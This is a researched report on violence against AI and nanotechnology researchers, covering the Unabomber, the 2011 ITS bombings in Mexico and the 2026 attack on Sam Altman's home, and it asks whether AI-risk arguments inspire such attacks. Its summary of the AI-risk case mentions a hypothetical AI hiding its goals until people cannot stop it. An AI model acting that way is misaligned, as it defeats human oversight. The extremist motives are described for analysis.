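# Attacks on AI and nanotechnology researchers, and whether arguments about technology risk inspire violence

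## What counts as an attack on researchers, and what counts as a technology-risk motive

Since the late 1970s a small number of people have attacked scientists and executives with bombs, guns and fire because of the technology they develop. Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 in a bombing campaign that began in 1978. In 2011 a Mexican group called Individualidades Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (ITS) claimed to have sent letter bombs to researchers in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In April 2026 US prosecutors accused a 20-year-old Texan, Daniel Moreno-Gama, of throwing a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

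People who attack AI and nanotechnology researchers tend to explain themselves in writing, and some describe a coming technological catastrophe. Many scientists also argue, publicly and peacefully, that advanced AI could kill everyone. People disagree about whether these peaceful arguments contribute to the violence, and the question is easily confused because the attacks had different targets and the attackers had different reasons.

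### Anti-technology extremism

Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer in international relations at the University of Bath, has written the fullest academic account of this violence. *Stop the Machines* (Lubrano, 2025), an essay on his book of the same name, describes anti-technology extremism as an ideological current whose adherents see the existence of modern technology as an intolerable threat. They have given up on regulation and reform, and they want to destroy technology by violence. This definition excludes people who want one product banned, however angry they are, and people who hope to dismantle industrial society by persuasion.

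Lubrano finds four beliefs that recur among such extremists. They see technology as a "megamachine", a single system that has absorbed people along with their tools and cannot be repaired one part at a time. They believe they are defending nature and humanity. They expect an imminent apocalypse, so they believe they must act urgently. And they favour attacks by individuals or small leaderless cells to hasten the collapse of industrial civilisation.

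People whose politics are otherwise opposed share these beliefs. Insurrectionary anarchists think an elite is using technology to build a "prison-society". Eco-extremists defend wild nature against civilisation and accept indiscriminate killing. ITS later called its own outlook eco-extremism. Eco-fascists think technology cuts the tie between a race and its land.

*War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) divides the violence into two kinds, according to what the attacker hopes to achieve. The first is attacks on people who represent technology, such as scientists and company heads. These are meant to persuade others by example, which anarchists traditionally called "propaganda of the deed". The second is attacks on infrastructure, such as data centres, power grids and railways, which are meant to damage the system itself. In January 2026, for instance, a German anarchist network called the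 Vulkangruppe claimed an attack on power cables in Berlin that cut electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The two kinds sometimes overlap. Anarchists who attacked Tesla dealerships in several European cities in 2025 damaged property, but Lubrano counts the campaign with the attacks on representatives because it struck at the interests of a particular person, Elon Musk.

It is less clear that the Altman case belongs under this heading. Someone who fears superhuman AI may not object to aircraft, vaccines or the electricity grid, and so may lack the belief in a megamachine that Lubrano treats as fundamental. Lubrano groups the case with those of individuals who have no ties to a particular ideology. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* argues instead that AI is turning anti-technology extremism from an appendage of other ideologies into a worldview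 of its own. A handful of incidents cannot settle this, but they do show that "anti-technology" is too broad a term for motive, and that an attack on an AI company is not by itself evidence of hatred for technology.

### Whom and what attackers choose

Targets fall into five classes: researchers, executives, research sites, infrastructure and public officials. Researchers are people who do scientific work, in universities or companies. Research sites include laboratories and campuses. One example is the technology centre under construction at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, where anarchists claimed an incendiary attack in April 2026. The public officials are mostly local ones who vote on data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The Soufan Center's *IntelBrief* (2026) reports that most violent rhetoric about AI infrastructure names data centres as targets,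 but that local officials often receive vitriol too.

This report counts executives of AI laboratories as researchers, even though some have never done research. Much of the leading work in AI takes place inside companies, where executives decide what researchers build and how fast. A stronger reason is that attackers have not distinguished between the two groups. Veilleux-Lepage (2026), in *Beyond Misuse*, points out that Kaczynski attacked computer scientists, geneticists and airline executives in a single campaign, and that two Italian anarchists shot Roberto Adinolfi, the head of a nuclear engineering firm, in 2012 on similar grounds. In each case the attackers chose victims as representatives of a system, regardless of what the victims had personally done.

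Veilleux-Lepage adds a practical reason to consider executives and researchers together. As executives hire guards, danger may shift to researchers on open campuses, who are easier to reach and could be targeted for the same reasons. Veilleux-Lepage bases this prediction on theory and historical analogy and does not test it against a dataset of attacks. But it would be odd to study the safety of researchers and ignore violence against the people who employ them.

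Espionage and the killing of scientists by states are separate subjects. A government that steals a laboratory's designs or kills a rival's weapons scientist usually wants the technology for itself or wants to keep it from an enemy. It does not object to the technology itself, so these cases are not evidence about whether warnings of technological danger lead people to violence.

### Five motives

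#### Extinction or loss of control

The AI-risk argument is that advanced AI may cause human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Its proponents commonly say that AI is improving quickly and that companies may soon build systems far more intelligent than any person, perhaps with AI doing much of the design. They point out that developers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and argue that nobody can therefore be sure what goals the systems will end up pursuing. If a system much cleverer than its makers pursues the wrong goals, they argue, it may hide this until people can no longer stop it, and people may not get a second chance to build it safely.

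People who accept some version of this argument disagree about how likely the disaster is and what to do about it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, calls extinction the default outcome and wants AI development to stop until researchers know how to make such systems safe. In a 2023 statement signed by many leading AI scientists, the Center for AI Safety said only that reducing the risk of extinction "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (reprinted in Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*). The argument also has critics, including Kraus (2025), whose *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* reviews the best-known book that makes it and finds the case still open.

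Most people who hold the AI-risk argument reject violence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is among the most pessimistic voices in the debate, wants an international treaty backed by the force of states. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he distinguishes that force, which people can foresee and avoid by obeying the law, from individual violence, which he opposes. The Future of Life Institute called the attack on Altman's home "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that both of those campaign groups also condemned it. Organisations have obvious reasons to condemn an attack, and their statements do not establish that every follower agrees. However, Lubrano (2026), who studies extremism and belongs to none of these groups, similarly notes in *A Silent Escalation*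 that most people who voice concerns about technology, including fear of extinction, do not advocate violence.

Veilleux-Lepage points out that fear of extinction is an unusual motive because the harm lies wholly in the future. A worker who has lost a job to a machine can point to harm already done, but a person motivated by extinction risk must rely on a forecast and on a belief that lawful political action will come too late.

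#### Loss of human freedom and of wild nature

Kaczynski blamed the technological order for destroying human autonomy, and ITS attacked scientists in the name of wild nature. Anarcho-primitivists, who regard civilisation itself as oppressive and want a return to pre-industrial life, share much of this outlook. Italian police arrested a 26-year-old anarcho-primitivist in Rome in April 2026 on suspicion of preparing terrorist acts. Opposition to technology itself is easy to confuse with fear of extinction, since both involve talk of humanity's survival. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether perfectly safe and obedient AI would remove the objection. It would for someone afraid of extinction, but not for Kaczynski, who objected to the technological system even when it worked as intended.

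#### Surveillance, war and state power

Other attackers object to what governments and armies do with technology now, and their complaints don't depend on forecasts about superhuman machines. In November 2025 an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI data centre at Meudon, near Paris. According to Lubrano, the cell accused the operator, Equinix, of complicity in mass surveillance and in the war in Gaza. The cells that claimed the Pisa attack denounced the links between research and warfare.

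#### Local or economic harm

This motive covers lost jobs, electricity prices, water, noise and land. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* found in June and July 2026 that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. A view this common is little help in predicting who will turn violent, but there was evidence of it at the scene of at least one attack. In April 2026 someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and a note there read "No Data Centers".

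#### Personal grievance or delusion

Some threats involve no theory of technology. South Korean police raided a man's home after he threatened to blow up the headquarters of Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had apparently been joking, out of frustration with Claude's answers, according to Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). Cases involving delusion are harder to classify, because a deluded person may borrow the vocabulary of AI risk or may believe an entirely private story that involves a chatbot. These two kinds of case should not count as the same evidence.

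Real cases often mix these motives. The Vulkangruppe presented its Berlin attack as a blow against both the fossil fuel industry and the electricity demand of AI. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote about extinction, but Lubrano notes that he had also called for "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors have charged with killing the head of a health insurance company. Lubrano complains that no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks exists and that researchers have often classified even Kaczynski under environmentalism, so any count of attacks by motive is provisional.

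### Protest, sabotage, threats and terrorism

Lawful protest includes marches, petitions and lobbying, which PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) lists as the group's methods. In civil disobedience, protesters break the law openly and without violence, usually expecting arrest, for example by sitting down in front of an office door. Sabotage damages or disables property. Civil disobedience and sabotage can be hard to tell apart. In 2018 Greenpeace France crashed a drone shaped like Superman into a building at a nuclear plant near Lyon to expose its poor security, and Veilleux-Lepage thinks somebody may try a similar stunt at a data centre.

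A threat is a statement that someone will do harm, and it can be a crime even if no one acts on it. Hostile talk is far more common than preparation for an attack. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* therefore advises analysts to look for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement towards action, rather than opposition to AI alone.

"Terrorism" is the most contested of these words, and scholars use it more freely than American law does. Section 2331(5) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18*, which Congress added in 2001, defines domestic terrorism by three conditions, all of which must hold:

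1. The activities involve acts that endanger human life and violate federal or state criminal law.
2. They "appear to be intended" to do at least one of the following: intimidate or coerce a civilian population; influence government policy by intimidation or coercion; or affect a government's conduct by mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping.
3. They occur primarily within the territorial jurisdiction of the United States.

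Sabotage that puts nobody in danger does not meet the first condition. An attack on a company executive is harder to classify under the second, because a company is not a government and its staff may not count as a "civilian population." A federal regulation has a broader definition, which covers force against property as well as people and coercion of any "segment" of the population. AI researchers would more easily fit that description.

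According to the Congressional Research Service's *Domestic Terrorism* (2021), federal law defines domestic terrorism but does not make it a crime in itself, so prosecutors must charge other offences, though terrorism may affect the sentence. In the Altman case, for example, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) announced charges of attempted destruction of property by explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. The US attorney said that prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

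### The main cases

A claim of responsibility is weaker evidence than a conviction. For example, Lubrano writes that ITS killed a scientist in Mexico in 2011, while Veilleux-Lepage more cautiously describes this as an attack that ITS claimed. The table lists the target, apparent motive and supporting evidence for each case.

| Case | Target | Motive | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unabomber, US, 1978–1995 | Researchers, executives | Freedom and wild nature | Guilty plea |
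| Letter bombs, Mexico, 2011 | Researchers | Freedom and wild nature | Claimed by ITS |
| Killing of a biotechnology researcher, Mexico, 2011 | Researcher | Wild nature, if ITS did it | Claimed by ITS, unproven |
| Shooting of Roberto Adinolfi, Genoa, 2012 | Executive | State and industrial power | Convictions |
| Parcel bomb to mining executive Óscar Landerretche, Santiago, 2017 | Executive | Wild nature | Claimed by ITS |
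| Data centre arson, Meudon, 2025 | Infrastructure | Surveillance and war | Claimed by anarchists |
| Power cables, Berlin, January 2026 | Infrastructure | Nature; AI's energy use | Claimed by the Vulkangruppe |
| Shooting at Ron Gibson's home, Indianapolis, April 2026 | Public official | Local harm | Note at the scene |
| Incendiary attack, Pisa, April 2026 | Research site | War | Claimed by anarchists |
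| Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters, April 2026 | Executive, company offices | Extinction | Federal charges, untried |
| Threat against Anthropic, South Korea, 2026 | Company offices | Personal grievance | Police raid; apparently a joke |

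## The Unabomber's attacks on scientists and his argument against technology

Kaczynski left more evidence of his reasons than most people who attack scientists. He forced two newspapers to publish his 35,000-word essay, "Industrial Society and Its Future", by threatening to kill again. Investigators found 40,000 handwritten journal pages in his cabin, according to the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008). He had entered Harvard at 16 and taught mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, before he resigned in 1969. From the early 1970s he lived mostly in Montana, in a cabin without electricity or running water.

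### Sixteen bombs

Kaczynski mailed or planted 16 bombs between May 1978 and April 1995. The FBI called the case UNABOM because the early targets were universities and airlines.

| Date | Target | People hurt |
|---|---|---|
| May 1978 | University of Illinois, Chicago | A police officer |
| May 1979 | Northwestern University | John Harris, student |
| November 1979 | Airliner in flight | 18 people, by smoke |
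| June 1980 | Percy Wood, president of United Airlines | Wood |
| October 1981 | University of Utah | Nobody |
| May 1982 | Patrick Fischer, computer scientist | Janet Smith, his secretary |
| 1982 | University of California, Berkeley | Diogenes Angelakos, professor |
| May 1985 | University of California, Berkeley | John Hauser, graduate student |
| 1985 | Boeing | Nobody |
| 1985 | James McConnell, University of Michigan professor | Nicklaus Suino, his assistant |
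| December 1985 | Computer rental shop, Sacramento | Hugh Scrutton, killed |
| February 1987 | Computer shop, Salt Lake City | Gary Wright |
| June 1993 | Charles Epstein, geneticist | Epstein |
| June 1993 | David Gelernter, computer scientist | Gelernter |
| December 1994 | Thomas Mosser, public relations executive | Mosser, killed |
| April 1995 | California Forestry Association | Gilbert Murray, its president, killed |

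Every account gives three dead, but the number of injured varies. The usual figure is 23, which Mello (2000) gives in *The Non-Trial of the Century*. The FBI counts 24, the Los Angeles Times' *Kaczynski Admits Guilt and Will Get Life Term* gives 29, and the judges in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Kaczynski* (2001) mention only nine. Much of the difference probably comes from how each source counts the people on the airliner. In a 1998 sentencing memorandum quoted by Mello, prosecutors named ten wounded survivors and added 18 passengers and crew who needed treatment for smoke inhalation.

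Nobody seriously disputes that Kaczynski carried out the bombings. In January 1998 he pleaded guilty to 13 federal charges over five of them, three that killed people and two that maimed Epstein and Gelernter. He also admitted the other 11. A judge sentenced him to four consecutive life terms plus 30 years. He later argued that his plea had been involuntary, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim.

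### How he chose his victims

Kaczynski picked his individual victims at random from library research, as the FBI concluded, but he had decided in advance what kinds of people to attack. He wrote in his journal that his ambition was "to kill a scientist, big businessman, government official, or the like". He took the name on his first parcel from a list of professors in technical fields. When the parcel would not fit into a campus postbox, he left it near a science building, hoping a science student would pick it up. Seven of the 16 bombs went to people or places connected with computing.

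Kaczynski often hurt people other than his targets. A secretary and an assistant opened parcels meant for professors, and Murray opened one addressed to another man. None of the three people Kaczynski killed was a researcher.

Hugh Scrutton, the first person the Unabomber killed, was 38 and had recently opened his computer rental business. Around noon on 11 December 1985 he walked into the car park behind the shop and tried to move a bomb that looked like a piece of wood with nails sticking out of it. It exploded, and he died there while a co-worker and a passer-by tried to save him.

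After a witness saw him in Salt Lake City in 1987, Kaczynski stopped his bombings for six years. He resumed with two parcel bombs in the same week. Charles Epstein, who studied prenatal disorders at the University of California, San Francisco, opened the first at home on 22 June 1993. Press accounts of his injuries differ. The Minnesota Daily reported that he lost several fingers, while the Los Angeles Times' *Unabomber Sentenced to Life in Prison* reported that he lost part of an arm. Prosecutors told the court that he had permanent injuries to his hand, arm, face and hearing.

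On 24 June David Gelernter, a professor of computer science at Yale, opened the other parcel in his office. He survived because he managed to stagger down five flights of stairs and across a street to a clinic. The explosion permanently damaged his hand, arm, body and sight. (The exact days come from the Los Angeles Times' *Recap of the Unabomber Case*; prosecutors gave only the month.)

Nearly two years later, Kaczynski wrote to Gelernter to mock him for opening the parcel. He sneered at people with advanced degrees and complained of how "techno-nerds like you are changing the world". The sneer was partly meant to mislead, since Kaczynski had noted in his journal that it would make him seem to have no advanced degree. He also warned two Nobel laureates, Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts, that stopping their genetics research would be good for their health.

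### Revenge or ideology

Prosecutors argued that the essay was a pretext and that Kaczynski killed out of hatred. By his own account, he first resolved to kill in 1966, when he was a graduate student, and the first person he thought of killing was a psychiatrist. In April 1971 he wrote that his motive was "simply personal revenge". At his sentencing he accused the prosecutors of discrediting him to discredit his views.

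Yet the prosecutors' own sentencing memorandum contains evidence of a political motive. Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, quotes another part of the 1971 entry from the memorandum, where Kaczynski wrote that he wanted revenge on "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment" for what was happening to freedom. Fleming concludes that Kaczynski had both motives. His psychology may help explain why he turned violent, but only his ideology explains why he attacked scientists and executives instead of people he had quarrelled with.

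His lawyers offered a third explanation, mental illness. A court-appointed psychiatrist found him competent to stand trial but thought he probably had paranoid schizophrenia. Mello, a law professor who advised Kaczynski informally, found no delusions in his beliefs about technology, and Fleming also sees little evidence of psychosis.

Kaczynski's wish to kill seems to have come before his argument against technology, which is evidence against the view that the argument made a peaceful man violent. Prosecutors said that the wish came several years before any serious concern about technology. That may overstate the gap, because Fleming quotes a letter of February 1969 in which Kaczynski already objected to scientific control of the wilderness. The argument gave him a class of enemies, and it may also have helped him to persist. He planned to murder a scientist in about 1971, lost his nerve,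 and spent years trying to overcome what he regarded as indoctrination against crime.

### The argument of "Industrial Society and Its Future"

Kaczynski sent the essay to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* in June 1995. It was published that September with the approval of the FBI's director and the attorney general, who hoped a reader would recognise the author.

Kaczynski starts from the psychological claim that people need goals that take effort to reach, and need to reach a reasonable share of them. He calls this the "power process". In his view, people in pre-industrial societies went through it whenever they found food or built a shelter, but industrial society has made survival so easy that people invent substitutes, such as sport, activism and the pursuit of wealth beyond what they need. He counts most scientific research among these "surrogate activities", and thinks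 scientists work mainly for the fulfilment and seldom from curiosity or a wish to help humanity. Because he thinks substitutes never fully satisfy, he blames modern life for widespread depression and anxiety.

Kaczynski also argued that people have lost control over what happens to them. *The Unabomber's Ethics* (Moen, 2019) quotes his comparison between a "primitive man", who can fight a fierce animal or search for food, and a modern person, who can do nothing about a nuclear accident or a large organisation.

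Kaczynski's next premise is that the parts of technology cannot be separated. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* explains that by "technology" he means a self-perpetuating system that traps even the people nominally in charge of it. He thinks society cannot keep modern medicine and discard the rest, because medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computing and an economy rich enough to pay for them.

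From this he infers that reform must fail. He argues that each new technology seems worth having on its own, but that together they take away people's freedom. Cars were useful to their first buyers, but then cities grew up around cars, walking became difficult, and more people had to buy one. Kaczynski expects the same of genetic engineering. Few people would oppose a technique that eliminates a hereditary disease, but enough such improvements would turn the human being into "an engineered product".

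He concludes that only a revolution against the whole system can restore freedom. He says revolutionaries should destroy factories and burn technical books, leaving only tools that a small community can make for itself, such as water wheels. He accepts that many people would suffer and die, and prefers this to "a long but empty and purposeless life". Kaczynski wrote little in the essay about how to carry out the revolution, but in his 2016 book, *Anti-Tech Revolution*, he proposed that a small, committed group should wait for a crisis and exploit it.

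### What he wrote about intelligent machines

In one passage Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. If people let the machines make their own decisions, he argues, nobody can guess what the machines will do, and humanity will be at their mercy. He expects people to rely on the machines more and more because their decisions bring better results, until society is too complicated for humans to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. He does not predict that the machines will seize power.

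Kaczynski thinks that if humans keep control of the machines, a small elite will hold it. The elite might exterminate everyone else, since it would no longer need their labour. Or it might keep them healthy, give them hobbies, and engineer them to want nothing more. Kaczynski writes that such people might be happy but "most certainly will not be free", and he compares them to domestic animals.

Parts of this resemble the AI-risk argument, especially the unpredictable machines and the gradual loss of control. But extinction is only one of the outcomes Kaczynski fears, and he finds the comfortable alternative intolerable too. Fleming identifies the essay's central concern as freedom, which to Kaczynski means being able to live according to natural human instincts. In his 2016 book, Kaczynski urged revolutionaries not to let even the risk of nuclear war deter them, which someone whose main aim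 was to prevent human extinction would be unlikely to do.

### Objections

Moen's main criticism is that Kaczynski counts the harms of technology and ignores the benefits. Average life expectancy at birth, for example, has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. Kaczynski admits that pre-industrial people were powerless against disease, but replies that they could accept it stoically. He never explains why modern people could not be stoic about bureaucracy. He also concedes that the law lets anyone live in the wild, as he did, but dismisses this because he considers any opportunity granted by society a "leash". No reform could succeed by these standards, so his conclusion depends more on how he defines success than on evidence about politics.

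Some of Kaczynski's worry is reasonable. Moen agrees that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of major inventions, and that competition pushes people to adopt them before anyone has regulated them. This makes control difficult, but governments have phased out leaded petrol and most of the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer without shutting down industry. Kaczynski could reply that these measures made nobody freer. His argument would then rest on his particular idea of freedom, and Moen complains that Kaczynski never openly states or defends the values behind it.

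Competition is at least as great a problem for revolution. Kaczynski argued in 2016 that groups which restrain their use of technology lose out to groups which do not. If so, as Moen points out, a revolution in one country would give an advantage to every country that kept its factories. The revolutionaries would have to win almost everywhere at once, and then destroy libraries and computers and imprison or kill scientifically trained people to prevent anyone from rebuilding. Kaczynski also held that no society can predict its own behaviour for long, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence that humanity has only two possible futures unless it gives up industry.

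Kaczynski doubted whether violence would be useful before he built his first bomb. In the 1971 journal entry he wrote that his crime might draw attention to technology, but that it would probably repel most people and that "opponents of freedom" might use it as a weapon. He admitted he could not tell whether he would do more good than harm. John Zerzan, an anarcho-primitivist writer who became one of his closest confidants, objected that parcel bombs could easily kill children or postal workers. Mosser's 15-month-old daughter had left the kitchen seconds before Mosser opened the parcel that killed him.

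The bombs got the essay into print, but Kaczynski's brother David recognised the ideas in it and went to the FBI. Agents arrested Kaczynski in April 1996. Computing and genetics had advanced throughout his 17-year campaign.

### Kurzweil and Joy

Kaczynski took much of his argument from nonviolent thinkers. According to UnHerd, Fleming traces Kaczynski's ideas to the French philosopher Jacques Ellul, the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. The technologists who later borrowed from Kaczynski were also nonviolent.

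Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who looks forward to people merging with intelligent machines, reprinted the passage on machines in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He thought Kaczynski had described real dangers of industrialisation, but found the proposed return to nature neither attractive nor feasible. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read the passage in Kurzweil's book and didn't learn who had written it until he turned the page. He quoted it in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* magazine in 2000.

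Joy admitted, in words that Moen quotes, that he "saw some merit in the reasoning" Kaczynski gave, even though Gelernter was Joy's friend and Joy believed he could easily have been the next target himself. He called the bombings "murderous and, in my view, criminally insane". He went on to warn that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might destroy humanity, and proposed that people agree to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

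Joy therefore accepted that people might drift into dependence on machines, but thought they could still choose to stop. Because he did not accept that reform is impossible, he had no reason to want a revolution, let alone a violent one. Moen finds similar worries in Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, two philosophers who favour using technology to enhance human beings. They recommend research into the risks, stronger institutions and international cooperation.

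### His readers today

Kaczynski died in 2023. His essay has been translated into more than a dozen languages, and Fleming describes it as a source of ideas for radicals from anarchists to neo-fascists. Interest in his ideas seems to have grown long after his arrest. HSToday quotes him as saying that he had found people willing to spend much time on research for him only since 2011. ITS emerged that year with ideas close to his, though he repudiated the group in 2012.

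On the far right, Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, copied parts of Kaczynski's essay into his manifesto. ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022) notes that the man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 also quoted Kaczynski. Neither man attacked scientists, and borrowed passages are weak evidence that Kaczynski's argument moved them to kill. Eco-fascists online call Kaczynski a "saint" and circulate jokes about "Uncle Ted", even though he rejected their white supremacism. HSToday suggests that his contempt for leftists adds to his appeal.

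Many anarchists admire him as well. HSToday calls him a primary inspiration for insurrectionary anarchism, although Fleming finds no sign that he had read the major anarchist thinkers. Lubrano reports that the anarcho-primitivist arrested in Rome allegedly took inspiration from him and ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers. The essay has also drawn readers outside both camps, including Luigi Mangione, who is charged with killing a health insurance executive and reportedly gave it four stars on the book-review site Goodreads.

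## The letter bombs sent to nanotechnology researchers in Mexico in 2011

Someone began sending bombs to scientists in Mexico 15 years after Kaczynski's arrest. A new group, Individualidades Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (ITS), claimed responsibility for the first in April 2011. Journalists have translated its name in several ways, including "Individuals Tending to Savagery" and "Individualists Tending towards the Wild". By the end of the year, bombs claimed by ITS had injured at least four people at three universities but killed no one.

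ITS's reasons are harder to establish than Kaczynski's. Agents found Kaczynski's private journals, which prosecutors could compare with his essay, but ITS left only public statements, which it wrote to frighten people and attract attention. No conviction for any of the 2011 bombs is publicly known.

### Where ITS came from

The fullest account of the campaign is *Armed Resistance* (Phillips, 2012), a feature in *Nature*. According to Mexican intelligence services, eco-anarchist groups had existed in the country for about ten years and had started by blowing up bank machines to protest against the economic and political system. Around 2008, the services said, some of these groups turned to anarcho-primitivism and began to blame industrial civilisation itself for destroying the environment.

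An anonymous security guide for Mexican universities and companies, *Medidas de Seguridad Mínimas para la Prevención y/o Atención de Atentados* (2011), gives a slightly different history, in which the violence began with the defence of animals, moved on to urban guerrilla tactics, and only then reached scientists. Both versions describe a wider milieu but don't show how ITS itself formed. Jorge Lofredo, an Argentine expert on armed movements quoted in Fox News' *Anti-tech group claims Mexico bombs*, thought the group was fairly new. ITS was trying to hurt people, whereas earlier blasts in Mexico City blamed on anarchists were small, he pointed out, and the bombers had tried not to hurt anyone.

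Nobody outside ITS knew how many members it had. The intelligence services believed the bombers were mostly young and well educated, because the group's statements referred to English-language texts that probably had no Spanish translation. But one well-read person could have written all the statements. Popular Science's *Unabomber-Inspired Group Sends Bombs to Nanotechnology Researchers* (2011) raised the possibility that a "lone soul" was pretending to be a group.

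Alfredo Castillo, the attorney general of the State of Mexico, also called ITS a movement with links to attacks in Spain and France, the Associated Press reported in *Mexico* (2011). He may have meant the looser movement that ITS belonged to. Phillips describes a largely leaderless network of "anti-civilisation" anarchists, and connects it with the attempted bombing of an IBM nanotechnology laboratory near Zurich in 2010 and the shooting of Roberto Adinolfi in Genoa in 2012. People in such a network can read and admire one another's work without having met.

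### The six devices

| Date in 2011 | Target | Result | Evidence of ITS's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Carlos Alberto Camacho Olguín, Polytechnic University of the Valley of Mexico, Tultitlán | Security guard hurt | ITS's claim |
| May | The same university | Bomb defused | ITS's claim; a note with the bomb |
| 8 August | Armando Herrera Corral, Monterrey Tec | Two academics hurt, one severely | ITS's claim; a burnt note; undisclosed details that matched |
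| September | Nanotechnology researcher, National Autonomous University, Cuautitlán | Security checks caught it | ITS's claim, which the authorities never confirmed |
| November | Greenpeace Mexico, Mexico City | Found before it went off | Attribution in *Nature* |
| December | A teacher at the Polytechnic University of Pachuca | Another teacher burned | ITS's claim |

#### April and May

Camacho was head of engineering and nanotechnology at his university. Reports conflict about the two bombs sent there. Phillips writes that the April bomb wounded a security guard and that the university disposed of the May bomb before it hurt anyone. But Gerardo Herrera Corral (2011), a physicist whose brother ITS attacked that August, wrote in his *Nature* essay *Stand up against the anti-technology terrorists* that the April device did not explode. Fox News, summarising ITS's statement, reported that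 the injury happened in May and that the victim was a maintenance worker. The Associated Press took the same statement to mean that Camacho had set off the bomb himself.

Phillips's version is probably the best, because it was written more than a year later, when there had been time to sort out the confusion. In all these accounts, Camacho was the first target. The note with the second bomb, as Herrera Corral quotes it, said that ITS had attacked Camacho the month before and was now attacking the institution. It called him Oscar Camacho, and the press repeated the name.

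Neither bomb seems to have received much attention abroad. In a statement that May, ITS told professors and students to beware of every suspicious shape on campus, and said it would punish them for what they wanted to do to the Earth.

#### The bomb at Monterrey Tec

Armando Herrera Corral was a computer scientist at the Monterrey Institute of Technology and Higher Education (Monterrey Tec), a private university. He directed the technology park at its campus on the outskirts of Mexico City. On 8 August he received a parcel the size of a shoebox, covered in official-looking stamps, with a label saying he had won an award. He shook it and felt something solid move inside. Excited and a little nervous, he took it down the hall to Alejandro Aceves López, a friend who did research in robotics.

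According to Phillips, Aceves sat down at his desk to open the parcel. In Gerardo's account, Armando came to share the moment over coffee and opened it himself. Either way, Aceves was sitting, and the blast hit him in the chest, where metal pierced one of his lungs. Armando, who was standing, had burns to his legs and a burst eardrum.

Early reports said that neither man's injuries were life-threatening. Gerardo later told Phillips that Aceves had been in intensive care and would have problems for the rest of his life, because surgeons could not remove a piece of shrapnel close to his heart. Police said that only part of the explosive had gone off. They thought the full charge could have brought down some or all of the building and killed dozens of other researchers.

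Neither man was a nanotechnologist. ITS said it had chosen Armando because he ran the centre that turned the university's research into commercial technology, and because Monterrey Tec had "staked everything" on nanotechnology. It was also pleased to have injured a roboticist. In the same statement, it listed six other universities and five more researchers at Monterrey Tec as possible targets.

#### The parcel that contained books

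The next day, police removed a suspicious package from a research institute in Mexico City. The federal attorney general's office said it presumably contained explosives, according to Fox News' *Anti-tech extremists linked to letter bombs sent to academics in Mexico* (2011). Americas Quarterly's *Rogue Group Attacks Nanotechnology in Mexico* went further and said that the authorities had defused a second device. Some later accounts place the discovery in Irapuato, a city in another state.

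The institute's spokeswoman soon told local media that the package held only books. The addressee, Gerardo Herrera Corral, said the same. He worked at the Centre for Research and Advanced Studies (Cinvestav), part of the National Polytechnic Institute, which may explain why some reports named one institution and some the other. He wrote that the parcel had reached him in an unusual way and had tested positive for explosives, but that the bomb squad declared a false alarm when it found the books. His first reaction had been to leave the country.

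It would therefore be wrong to count this as a seventh device, or to say that ITS attacked both brothers. The report of a defused bomb grew quickly out of a statement that an official had qualified with "presumably".

#### September to December

In September, security checks caught a letter bomb addressed to a nanotechnology researcher at the Cuautitlán campus of the National Autonomous University of Mexico. In October, a parcel exploded at a courier company and hurt three workers. The authorities blamed ITS, which never claimed responsibility. In November, the staff of Greenpeace Mexico found an incendiary device in their courtyard. ITS regarded Greenpeace as too soft on environmental issues.

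The last bomb of the year reached the Polytechnic University of Pachuca in December. io9's *Are you pro-technology?* reports that the letter exploded while a teacher was opening it under a special security procedure, giving the teacher minor burns. It was addressed to another member of staff, and people at the university had already noticed that it was suspiciously heavy.

ITS also claimed the shooting of the biotechnology researcher Ernesto Méndez Salinas that November, but investigators later blamed an unrelated criminal gang.

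#### How good the evidence is

The evidence of ITS's responsibility is strongest for the August bomb. Police found a charred text signed by ITS in the wreckage. The next day, ITS posted a statement online that described the device, and a spokeswoman for the state prosecutors said the description matched what investigators had found. Officials had not released those details, so whoever wrote the statement either took part in the attack or knew someone who did.

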